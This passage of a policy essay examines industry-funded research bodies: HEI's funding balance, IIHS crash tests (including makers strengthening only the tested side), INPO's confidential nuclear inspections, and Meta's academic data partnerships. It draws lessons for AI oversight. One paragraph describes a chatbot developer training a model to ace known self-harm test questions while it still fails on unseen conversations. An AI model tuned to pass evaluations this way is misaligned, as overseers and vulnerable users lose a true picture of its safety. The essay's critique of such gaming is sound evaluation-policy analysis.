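### Slow answers to agreed questions

HEI is slow. The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's letter to the published report. HEI spent nearly a year of that appointing the expert panel, choosing the team and settling the terms of access to the data. In March 2025, HEI published a study of how the lockdowns of early 2020 affected air pollution and deaths. At the end of that year, it was still reviewing another study, on air pollution and COVID-19 in California. This delay matters less for air pollution than it would for many products, because fine particles in 2025 were much the same as in 2020. A chatbot developer could replace its model several times before a comparable study came out.

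The payers also influence what HEI studies. Greenbaum said in 2022 that sponsors had input into priorities but "no involvement in study selection, oversight, or review". This limits their power, and payers who disagree should at least stop each other from dropping a topic that only one of them dislikes. But the arrangement doesn't protect a topic that neither wants studied. For instance, car makers and the EPA might both be embarrassed by research into a danger that both had overlooked for years.

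HEI's design also relies on the regulator and the industry being opponents, which depends on who runs the government. The federal record of HEI's latest grant lists it under three EPA goals: clean air, "American energy dominance" and "American auto jobs". These are the agency's own labels, not conditions on HEI's research. But an EPA that wants to protect car makers' jobs is a weaker counterweight to car makers, even if it pays exactly half of HEI's funding.

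Oil companies are a further complication, because ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group, support HEI, and one of HEI's programmes studies pollution from oil and gas drilling. The programme has its own research and review committees, according to HEI Energy, and its first reports were not especially favourable to the industry. One found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. Another found small increases in barium and strontium in some of Pennsylvania's water, which the researchers linked to leaks or spills. A third was more favourable to drillers and suggested that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps to limit harmful exposure.

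The choice of subject is more open to criticism. All ten of the programme's published or pending studies in the Health Effects Institute's 2025 annual report are about what people near wells breathe, drink or hear, and none measures whether they become ill more often. This may be innocent, since researchers need to know what people are exposed to before they can study the effects. But an oil company would also much rather fund studies of exposure than a study of childhood leukaemia. If studies of illness never follow, the sponsors will have paid for good research that doesn't answer the question people living near wells care about most, which is whether the wells make them ill.

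### Whether the EPA still pays half

In spring 2025, the Health Effects Institute's *About HEI* page described the institute as receiving "balanced funding" from government and industry. A later version of its *HEI Sponsors* page says that HEI "typically" receives balanced funding from the EPA and the vehicle industry. The word "typically" is weak evidence that HEI was retreating from its earlier claim, because the reanalysis also used it in 2000. The accounts in the 2025 annual report are more informative.

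| Income, years to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core air-pollution programme | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| Other | $1.01 million | $0.64 million |
| Total | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |

The EPA's core grants fell by almost half in a year, while industry's contributions hardly changed. If all the industry money went to the core programme, the EPA's share of that programme fell from 45% to 30%. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some of the industry money came from oil companies and probably pays for the energy research. The accounts do not separate that money from the car makers' contributions. But even if car makers gave only $4.3 million, the same amount the EPA had given the year before, the EPA's share in 2025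 would have been about a third.

Federal audits show a longer decline. HEI spent $6.0 million of EPA grant money in the year to June 2023 and $4.3 million the next year, according to ProcurementExpress' *Health Effects Institute* page. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 379806* puts the figure for the year to June 2025 at $1.9 million. (The auditors found no problems with how HEI had spent it.)

The EPA still supplied 56% of HEI's total income in 2025, counting the energy contracts, which was more than industry supplied. But money for energy research does not restore the balance between EPA and industry funding in the core programme, where HEI studies car makers' products. A government contract also usually gives the agency more say over the work than a grant does.

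In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new core grant of $15 million over five years, an average of $3 million a year, which is about half of what HEI spent from EPA grants in 2023. If industry's payments stay the same, the EPA will supply roughly 36% to 41% of the core money, depending on how much of the industry money comes from oil companies. The EPA will probably pay more than it did in 2025, but it no longer pays half of the programme for which HEI promised balanced funding. The old grant may have been running out in 2025, which would explain the size of that year's drop but not why the new grant is so much smaller than EPA funding a few years earlier.

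HEI could not easily survive the loss of either payer. In the year to June 2025, it spent $2.5 million more than it received, its third annual deficit in a row. It was mostly spending money that donors had given earlier for particular purposes, which makes the deficit less worrying. But it had only $2.1 million in reserves that it could use freely, enough for about seven weeks. Tax filings on ProPublica's *Health Effects Institute* page show that its debts exceeded its assets in June 2015.

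Industry funding is also less secure than the steady total suggests. In 2000, 28 makers and marketers of vehicles and engines sponsored HEI. The 2025 annual report lists 19. Mergers may explain some of the drop, but each company that leaves makes HEI more dependent on the rest.

Losing either funder would also damage HEI's credibility. If the EPA left, HEI would be funded by industry, and campaigners would have more reason to doubt its reassuring findings despite its unusually good rules. HEI would be like other recipients of government grants if the car makers left, and companies could go back to paying for rival studies.

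## Crash tests paid for by insurers and plant inspections paid for by nuclear operators

The Health Effects Institute takes money from two funders who usually want different answers. Researchers can also get honest findings by taking money from companies that lose money when a product hurts people. American car insurers pay the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) to crash cars and publish the results. The companies that run American nuclear plants pay the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect those plants, and INPO keeps the results private.

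### Testers with no car to sell

Three insurance associations, which together represented 80% of the US car insurance market, founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 to support other organisations' work on road safety. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, it became a research organisation ten years later under William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief. It has published crash ratings since 1995. Insurers and their associations still provide all of its funding.

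Insurers pay for crashes no matter who made the car, so they gain from safer cars and have no reason to protect any particular maker. Car makers do not fund the ratings, choose the tests or approve the results. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, the institute buys the cars from dealers, as an ordinary customer would, so a maker cannot send a specially strengthened one. A maker can ask for a test outside the regular schedule, but it then reimburses IIHS only for the car.

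The institute is much less independent of insurers, who also save money in ways that have little to do with injuries. For example, the institute says its bumper tests led to the first federal bumper standard, and better bumpers mean smaller repair bills. It also seems unlikely to study whether insurers underpay crash victims. This dependence matters little to someone choosing a car, because both the buyer and the insurer want to avoid a crash.

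The insurers also have records that car makers do not control. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which they set up alongside IIHS in 1972, collects claims from companies with more than 85% of the US market for private vehicle insurance and publishes the losses for each make and model. Claims cover the many kinds of crash that customers have, while a crash test measures what happens to a dummy in one kind. The claims showed, for instance, that collision losses were 15% to 17% lower for vehicles with electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids. More makers then began to fit it, and the government now requires it on new passenger vehicles.

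Records of real crashes also provide a check on the tests. IIHS analysed 14 years of these records and found that, in head-on crashes between similar vehicles, drivers of cars rated good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. IIHS was evaluating its own test, and makers who do well in crash tests may also build safer cars in other ways. But such a large gap would be surprising if the test measured nothing useful.

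### Stronger on the tested side

By 2012 almost every new car did well in that original test, so IIHS introduced a harder one. In the small-overlap test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour with a quarter of its width, as it might if its front corner struck a tree. The barrier misses most of the car's crash-absorbing structure, which is in the middle of the front end. Most cars did badly at first. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 makers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards.

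IIHS had run its small-overlap test only on the driver's side. Its engineers then took seven small SUVs with good ratings in that test and crashed them on the passenger's side.

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Passenger side compared with driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical structure |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly weaker |
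| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much weaker |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much weaker |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Crushed inwards up to 10 inches further |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Crushed inwards up to 13 inches further |

Four of the seven were much weaker on the passenger's side. The RAV4's door came open, and the pillar that held the Rogue's door tore off. The other three are poor evidence of a structural problem. The differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could have been due to chance, and the Encore lost marks because a dummy's head slid between two airbags. Seven small SUVs are also too few to estimate how common the weakness was across the market.

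A buyer could not have seen the problem. Even after engineers removed the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. IIHS suspects that the makers of the Forester and the CX-5 strengthened the driver's side with a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness.

IIHS had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, and a car on the road always has a driver but not always a passenger, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. Someone who bought a RAV4 for its good rating would reasonably have assumed it covered both front seats.

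The best evidence that the test itself caused the difference comes from two of the SUVs, the RAV4 and the CR-V. IIHS ran its older frontal test, which uses 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of each, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Testers in countries where drivers sit on the right also use a test of this kind, so makers who sell one design worldwide have to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test. Toyota's engineers evidently knew how to protect a passenger and did so for the kind of crash that testers checked on both sides.

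IIHS began to rate the passenger's side in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first round had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). The next spring, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, as FenderBender (2018) reported. Ford's Escape was rated poor. Ford had reinforced its driver's side for the 2017 model year but not its passenger's side, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018). Most vehicles now do well on both sides. But in 2022 IIHS added a dummy to the back seat in its older frontal test, because makers had not extended all their front-seat improvements to the back.

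Designing to a test makes people safer. IIHS reports that drivers of cars with a good small-overlap rating are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. But once makers know the test, a good rating becomes weaker evidence about anything the test leaves out. IIHS found the problem because it ran an extra test that makers had not prepared for, and it had the money and freedom to publish an embarrassing result.

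The same problem would be worse for chatbots. A developer that knew the test questions about self-harm could train its model to answer them well, but the model might still respond badly to a teenager who used slang or raised the subject after a hundred messages. That training would cost much less than redesigning a car. Developers can also change a chatbot overnight after it is tested, while a car from a dealer stays the same. The Youth AI Safety Institute compares its chatbot ratings to crash tests, but the comparison works only if testers keep changing the questions and repeating the tests.

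### Inspections by people from other plants

The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that year. Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since. INPO describes its present organisation in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members, whose dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million. Chief executives of member companies sit on its board and approve the dues every year.

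INPO is very badly designed when judged against the Health Effects Institute. The companies it inspects control its budget and board and help write its standards. A council of outsiders can only advise. About a third of the technical staff are on loan, mostly from the industry, and many of them will return to plants that INPO inspects.

INPO's inspectors get extensive access in return. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how inspections worked at the time. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, including experienced staff from other companies, visited each plant. They studied the plant's data before they arrived, then watched people at work and tested operators in a simulator. They also judged the plant's safety culture, or whether its managers and staff put safety first. Unlike federal inspectors, who check whether a plant obeys the rules, INPO's teams compared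 it with the best practice they had seen elsewhere.

At the end of the inspection, the team met the company's chief executive and graded the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). INPO also told the chief executive about problems it only suspected. The company had to reply with a plan to fix the weaknesses listed in the written report, and the next team checked whether it had fixed them.

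If a company ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive can complain to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done so by 2007, but it warned that suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance. The public doesn't see INPO's inspection reports, but Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together, sees those of its members, and INPO says the results affect their premiums.

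The operators also have a financial reason to care about each other's plants. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, lets the government collect extra premiums from all operators after a serious accident at any one plant. The potential burden was large enough for the NRC to discuss it in a report to Congress. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC, argues that the Act created a "suicide pact" and that operators founded INPO when Three Mile Island made them notice it. This is plausible, but the shared liability existed before the accident, so it cannot have been enough by itself to make them found INPO. Operators probably also feared that another accident would turn voters and regulators against every plant in the country.

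Nuclear plants became much more reliable under INPO, but we cannot tell how much of the improvement was INPO's doing, because every plant belonged to it and none was left for comparison. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Operators also had a financial reason to keep their plants running, since a plant earns nothing while it is shut down.

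### The fight over INPO's reports

INPO says plant staff speak frankly because they trust it to keep their words private. It gave the NRC its reports on safety incidents on condition that the NRC did not pass them on without permission. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, and the group challenged the refusal in court.

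The case lasted eight years. A trial judge ruled for the NRC twice, and each time a panel of appeal judges sent the case back. In 1987 the panel pointed out that the NRC could have ordered the operators to hand over the reports. In 1991 it asked for testimony from ordinary plant workers about whether they would stop talking to INPO if the reports became public.

The courts never had to answer that question. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit threw out the 1991 decision and ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The majority held that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not normally make it public. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 Under Critical Mass* (1993). In a different case in 2019, the Court made business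 secrets easier to protect by ruling that companies need not show that disclosure would hurt them competitively, as FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* explains.

Under the 1992 ruling, regulators who let companies submit safety reports voluntarily get them quickly and perhaps in franker form, but the public loses its best chance of seeing them. Requiring the reports gives the public a stronger claim to see them, though companies may then write less down. The majority may have been right that secrecy produces better reports, since a worker would understandably hesitate to criticise a boss in public, but no one was required to prove that it does.

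### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the boric acid in it had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which wasn't designed to hold the pressure, still contained it. GAO, Congress's audit office, called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

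The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that plants had been reporting damage from leaks like this one for more than 30 years. The NRC and the industry had considered this kind of damage in 1993, and concluded that plants would notice a leak before it did much harm. At Davis-Besse the acid left deposits so hard that staff used crowbars to break them off. The task force concluded that the hole was preventable, and blamed the plant, the NRC and the wider industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks.

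INPO existed largely to spread such lessons, and its inspectors had presumably visited Davis-Besse several times while the acid was leaking. The public does not know what they told the plant's managers. INPO may have missed the warning signs, or it may have seen them and failed to get the company to act. According to INPO's 2007 report, no plant had received a 5, the lowest grade, for more than a decade, so Davis-Besse cannot have received one in the years just before workers found the hole. Either INPO thought the plant was safer than it was, or it withheld that grade.

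Publication alone would not have solved this. The NRC, a public regulator with legal powers, published its ratings and was about as wrong as anyone. In 1997 it rated Davis-Besse superior in maintenance, engineering and plant support and good in operations. In late 2001 it drafted an order to shut the plant down for an inspection, then let it run for about six more weeks. Still, outsiders could read the NRC's ratings afterwards and ask what had gone wrong, which they could not do with INPO's.

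INPO's response was better. It wrote a confidential report that blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem. The public learned of the report only because someone leaked it to the New York Times, according to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002). INPO also told every plant to study the case, and from 2003 it sent specialist teams to look for leaks and corrosion. In 2007 it reported that every plant had carried out its recommendations and that plants were finding damage before it caused a leak. Although INPO's private network had failed to prevent the hole at Davis-Besse, it may well have been the fastest way to find others like it.

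Davis-Besse also shows the danger of relying on a payer's fear of losses. By the end of 2002 the hole had cost the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, about $400 million in repairs and replacement electricity, according to Ideastream Public Media's *Davis-Besse Documentary* (2002). FirstEnergy had more to lose than anyone else in the industry, yet one of its executives admitted that the plant had put production ahead of safety for a decade. Managers knew that a shutdown would cost about $10 million a month in replacement electricity, and it was much easier to ignore the cost of a hole that might not exist.

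### What AI developers and their insurers stand to lose

Car insurers can publish bad crash-test results because the car makers are not their customers. An insurer that covered an AI developer against lawsuits would want the developer's models to be safe, but a public report that a chatbot was dangerous would help people sue the developer, and the insurer would have to pay. It would probably prefer private inspections like those of INPO, whose members try to keep its documents out of lawsuits. AI liability insurance could therefore make models safer without the public learning much about them. AI developers already give some outside assessors access in exchange for confidentiality.

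The closer match to a car insurer would be a company that insures the people a chatbot might hurt. A health insurer, for example, loses money if a chatbot worsens a teenager's depression and the teenager needs treatment. But unlike a car insurer, which knows which model crashed, a health insurer will rarely know that a chatbot was involved, let alone which one. Many possible harms, such as loneliness, may never lead to a claim. An insurer that cannot measure a risk can also refuse to cover it, which costs much less than building a test laboratory.

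AI developers do not have the nuclear operators' incentives either. They can be sued over their own products, but they do not have to help pay for a rival's accident. They do share a political risk, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. But a developer could gain from a rival's scandal, because people who stop trusting one chatbot can switch to another the same day. Most American households in 1979 could not change their electricity company, so an operator had little to gain from another's accident. An operator could also let another company's engineers look around its plant without revealing much of commercial value, whereas an AI developer that let rivals examine its models would reveal much more.

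A government could create this shared exposure by making every developer of the most capable models contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any one company. The developers would then have a reason to inspect each other and to object when one neglected safety. This would work best for sudden, expensive disasters that clearly came from one company's model. It would do much less about slow harm to a chatbot's users, which no one may ever trace to a particular developer.

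## Meta and outside academics: research that depends on the company's data

IIHS buys the cars it tests from dealers, but a researcher who wants to know what Facebook or Instagram showed people last month has to get the records from Meta, which owns both. (The company was called Facebook until October 2021.) Meta has set up three large partnerships with outside academics since 2018, and in all three it gave up the right to veto their findings. The academics seem to have been honest and careful. But Meta prepared the data each time, and in the first two partnerships it emerged after publication that either a large part of the data was missing or Meta had changed its product during an experiment.

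### Social Science One

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. Facebook had to show that it would both guard its users' data and let outsiders study its effect on elections. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford proposed Social Science One as a way to do both. Charitable foundations, not Facebook, paid for the research. A commission of senior academics signed confidentiality agreements and worked out with the company which data outsiders should get. Researchers who won access could publish without Facebook's approval.

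Meta's *Policy guide* qualifies that last promise. Researchers must submit drafts before they share any work publicly, and the company marks confidential information and personal data for removal. It has no right to approve or reject the work itself. This rule is reasonable as long as Meta interprets "confidential" narrowly.

Social Science One therefore did fairly well on money, the choice of researchers and publication, but it had trouble with the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that researchers who joined waited almost two years for it. Facebook released the main dataset in January 2020. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, described it as more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links, each shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. For each link, researchers could see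 roughly how many people had viewed, clicked on or shared it, by month, country, age and gender. For Americans, the data also included an estimate of political leaning, based on the pages they followed.

The numbers were rough because Facebook had used differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to counts so that nobody can work out what any one person did. Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues (2020) applied it to single actions, such as one person's click on one link, in *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set*. If 40 Belgian women in their early twenties clicked on a link in one month, the dataset might give the number as 12, 75 or even minus 5. These errors tend to cancel out when a researcher adds up thousands of links, so the total is still a good estimate, but a researcher who studies a small group or an obscure website may learn almost nothing.

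Facebook cited privacy as a reason to restrict academics, and strong privacy protection was hard to argue against after Cambridge Analytica. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Facebook gave private companies less restricted data for free. The cut-off at 100 shares caused a separate problem. In 2021, a team led by Jennifer Allen found that leaving out rarely shared links could badly distort even basic statistics, such as how much of what people saw was fake news.

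A much larger flaw came to light in September 2021. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino in Italy had found that the researchers' data did not match a report Facebook had just published on its most popular posts, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook had left out of the researchers' data every American user whose political leaning it could not detect. The addendum to the 2021 research note by Allen's team puts this group at roughly half of Facebook's US users. People with no detectable leaning presumably read less about politics, so the data would have made Americans on Facebook look more political than they were.

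Facebook called this a technical error, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no sign that it was deliberate. To its credit, the company then invited Allen's team to rerun its analysis on corrected data, and the new results matched those of Facebook's own staff. Still, researchers had worked with the faulty data for well over a year. Neither the foundations' money nor the academic commission had protected them, and Giglietto could catch the mistake only because Facebook had published two inconsistent sets of figures.

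### The 2020 election study

While researchers were familiarizing themselves with that dataset, Facebook began a more ambitious project on the 2020 US election. King and Persily recommended two academics to lead it, Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Stroud and Tucker then recruited the rest of the 17-member team, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. They could pick only people who had already been involved with Social Science One, which saved time but meant that Meta had dealt with everyone on the team before.

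The project had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people and read the project's emails and drafts. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner about how the project had worked.

Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company and hired their own public relations firm to avoid using Meta's. They had the final say on how to design the studies, interpret the results and write them up. Meta staff were co-authors, including 12 on the best-known paper, but the company had no right to approve papers before publication.

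Meta could refuse anything that might endanger users' privacy or break a law or legal agreement. It also refused to let the academics invent new features. They could switch people to a simpler feed or pay them to stop using Facebook for a while, but they could not build a feed designed to reduce polarisation and test whether it worked. This seriously limited the research because regulators would want to know whether a better version of Facebook is possible.

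The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They could check the code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw data. Stroud and Tucker's team turned this down because they wanted no financial tie to Meta, and so gave up control of the data.

### The feed experiment

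The most widely discussed part of the project tested Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms, which decide what each user sees first. Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in July 2023. They had preregistered the experiment, meaning they publicly recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw posts in reverse chronological order, while the rest kept the normal algorithmic feed. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

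But surveys found no significant difference between the groups in polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes. This is decent evidence that changing one person's feed for three months during a heated campaign has little effect on that person's politics. It is much weaker evidence about how the algorithm affected the country over ten years, because everyone else kept using it.

### "Independence by permission"

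Wagner judged the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking". Munger quotes this judgment with approval in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* But Wagner did not think other companies and academics should copy the project, because the academics had "independence by permission". They were free to do honest work within limits that Meta had set and could have set differently.

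Some of the evidence for this verdict came from what may have been a misunderstanding. The lead academics on one paper wanted data on which users followed which others, and Meta told them they could not have it. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of them remarked that the data would have been nice to have. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data, then explained that another team on the project had a different kind. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. Outsiders who don't know what data a company records will often fail to ask the right question.

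Meta also influenced the order in which the papers came out. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the platforms, which they told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for America's divisions. There was an innocent reason to start with these experiments, which were the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed to it, as most people in their position would have. But a company that wanted good headlines would have given the same advice, and Wagner could not tell which motive had mattered.

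The two sides then disagreed about what the papers meant. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research finding "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation, as Tech Policy Press reported. This claim is hard to disprove, since few serious critics believe that Facebook alone polarised America. Wagner, *Science* and some of the academics objected. *Science* had headlined its package of papers "Wired to Split", and it refused Meta's request to add a question mark, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The academics did have some success, because Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out and held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

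### The 63 temporary measures

A more serious problem emerged in September 2024, when Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed algorithm around the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Meta made these changes while the feed experiment was running, and Guess and colleagues had not mentioned them in their paper. They had compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that suppressed misinformation more than usual, so a reader could easily have concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm was better than it was.

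Bagchi and colleagues estimated the size of the problem using the dataset Facebook had released through Social Science One, which by then covered a longer period. They counted views of news from more than a thousand outlets and identified untrustworthy ones using ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day on 3 November and stayed low until early March 2021.

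They did not calculate how much of the 40.9% gap the measures had caused, but a rough estimate is possible. If the measures cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% from election day onwards (51 of the experiment's 91 days) and had no effect on the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 32%. Facebook's ordinary algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported.

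This estimate warrants caution. Guess and colleagues defined untrustworthy content differently, as any post from a user with at least two reports for misinformation. People may also have turned to mainstream outlets for election results, which would have lowered the untrustworthy share even without Meta's measures. But false claims probably surged after the election, in which case the measures had a larger effect than the 24% suggests.

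It is less clear that the measures changed the result on polarisation, since untrustworthy outlets accounted for only a small minority of news views. Nobody can rerun the 2020 election with the normal algorithm to find out. The feed result had also already spread. Bagchi and colleagues illustrate how others had interpreted it by citing a 2024 review in *Nature* by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues. The review lists as a common misperception the idea that algorithms are largely responsible for exposure to problematic content.

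*Science* published the critique as an online letter, with a reply from the original authors and an editorial by its editor-in-chief, H. Holden Thorp. The authors had a partial defence, because they had warned in their paper that the results might differ under another ranking system. But readers could not have learned from this general caution that the ranking system had changed halfway through.

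Meta told Thorp that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call them "secret", which goes too far, because Facebook had said publicly at the time that it was changing its algorithm. Wagner told Thorp that the researchers had not discussed the subject widely. So the academics could have known something had changed, and perhaps should have asked. But only Meta knew all the changes, and the exact timing and effects of most of them are still not public.

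The critics could check the experiment only because Meta had given academics a second source of data. They had a data-sharing agreement with Meta, which took no part in their analysis. This is a point in favour of Social Science One, whose flawed dataset (since corrected) proved useful for checking Meta's later work. But when Bagchi and colleagues wrote, Facebook had not updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody could have used it to run the same check on the 2024 election.

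Munger thinks better disclosure would not be enough. *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* summarizes Munger's argument that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such experiments, so the precise numbers they produce may not apply a year later. Munger would have regulators force companies to measure and disclose their products' effects themselves. This would be faster, but it would return the research to the company with the most to lose from it, so someone else would still have to check the results.

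### The Instagram pilot

Meta's next partnership, on Instagram and the well-being of teenagers and young adults, fixed several of the weaknesses Wagner had found. The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that promotes transparent research, runs it with a grant from Meta and set out the rules in its *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being* (2024).

Academics first submitted a one-page proposal. Four unpaid outside editors scored the proposals without knowing who had written them, and if there were too many good ones, a lottery decided between them. The lottery is a good safeguard against industry choosing the researchers. The winners then wrote a full plan, called a registered report. Reviewers judge this plan before the researchers collect any data, and if the reviewers accept it, the editors commit to publishing the study whatever the results.

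Meta decided which data each team could have, but did so without seeing the researchers' names or hypotheses. If the editors accept a plan, they normally publish the team's data request and Meta's answer too, so readers can see what the company refused. Meta pays neither the researchers nor the participants. The researchers must find their own money, which keeps them independent of Meta but probably favours well-funded universities.

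The rules also exclude researchers with conflicts of interest, including "ideological" conflicts and membership of non-profit groups that might bias them. The Center, not Meta, applies this rule, but a strict reading could exclude a psychologist who belongs to a child-safety campaign.

Meta and the Center jointly issued the call for proposals, which limited the research to four subjects: how Instagram compares with other influences on teenagers, how its effects differ between countries, how they differ between social groups, and why studies find links between Instagram and well-being. For the last subject, they gave the example of whether people's existing beliefs about social media affect those links. All four are worth studying, but none is about Instagram's design, such as what its algorithm recommends to unhappy teenagers.

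Researchers could not have answered that question with the data anyway. Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026) lists what researchers can request.

| Activity | What Meta offers | What Meta withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at posts | Time and type of each post viewed | What the post showed or said |
| Likes and comments | Time of each one, sent or received | The words of the comment |
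| Direct messages | Time, type and whether the two people follow each other | The message and the other person's identity |
| Connections | Daily numbers of followers and of blocked accounts | Who they are |
| Advertisements | Time of each one viewed | What it advertised |

A researcher can therefore learn that a girl watched 200 short videos after midnight, but not whether they were about football or starving herself. Meta has good reason to protect other users, who did not agree to take part, but its own staff have used the kind of data it withholds. Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025) described an internal study of teenagers who said that Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that 10.5% of what these teenagers saw was close to eating-disorder content, compared with 3.3%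 for others. Meta's researchers stressed that this did not prove that Instagram made anyone feel worse. An outside team with the same data and a good survey might have been able to find out whether it did, but the pilot does not allow such a study.

One of the four approved teams has a partial way round this. Participants in the University of Adelaide's study can share when Instagram showed them a warning over sensitive or graphic content, and whether they clicked through to the content. This gives the researchers some information about the content without revealing it. It doesn't cover posts without a warning, which probably include most posts about dieting.

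Meta also prepares the records. It aims to deliver them, about 45 days after a team stops collecting data, to a secure computing centre in France where researchers can analyse them remotely. Before that, it removes the records of anyone whose consent is missing, along with deleted or deactivated accounts and any posts, comments and messages that users have deleted. Most people would expect this for privacy reasons, but it could hide harm. A boy who closes his Instagram account because of bullying would disappear from the Instagram data, and so would the post that attracted the bullies if he deleted it. Researchers can at least compare the survey answers of participants who dropped out with those of participants who stayed.

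Each participant's permission covers at most 30 days of data, before or after the day they give it, and researchers running longer studies have to ask again. This makes it harder to study harm that builds up slowly. Meta does not guarantee that the data are accurate or complete, and it asks researchers to report any problem within 30 days of delivery. Giglietto found the gap in the Social Science One data more than a year and a half after its release. After publication, up to three outside teams can reproduce each study, but they can use the Instagram data only to repeat the original analysis, so they cannot test new ideas about what the first team missed.

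The pilot has also been slow. Under the original timetable, final reports were to be in review by December 2025. In October 2026 the Center for Open Science's *Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* page listed four studies, at Stanford, Carleton, Princeton and Adelaide, and no results. None of the four appears to have published results by early December 2026.

### What preregistration can and cannot protect

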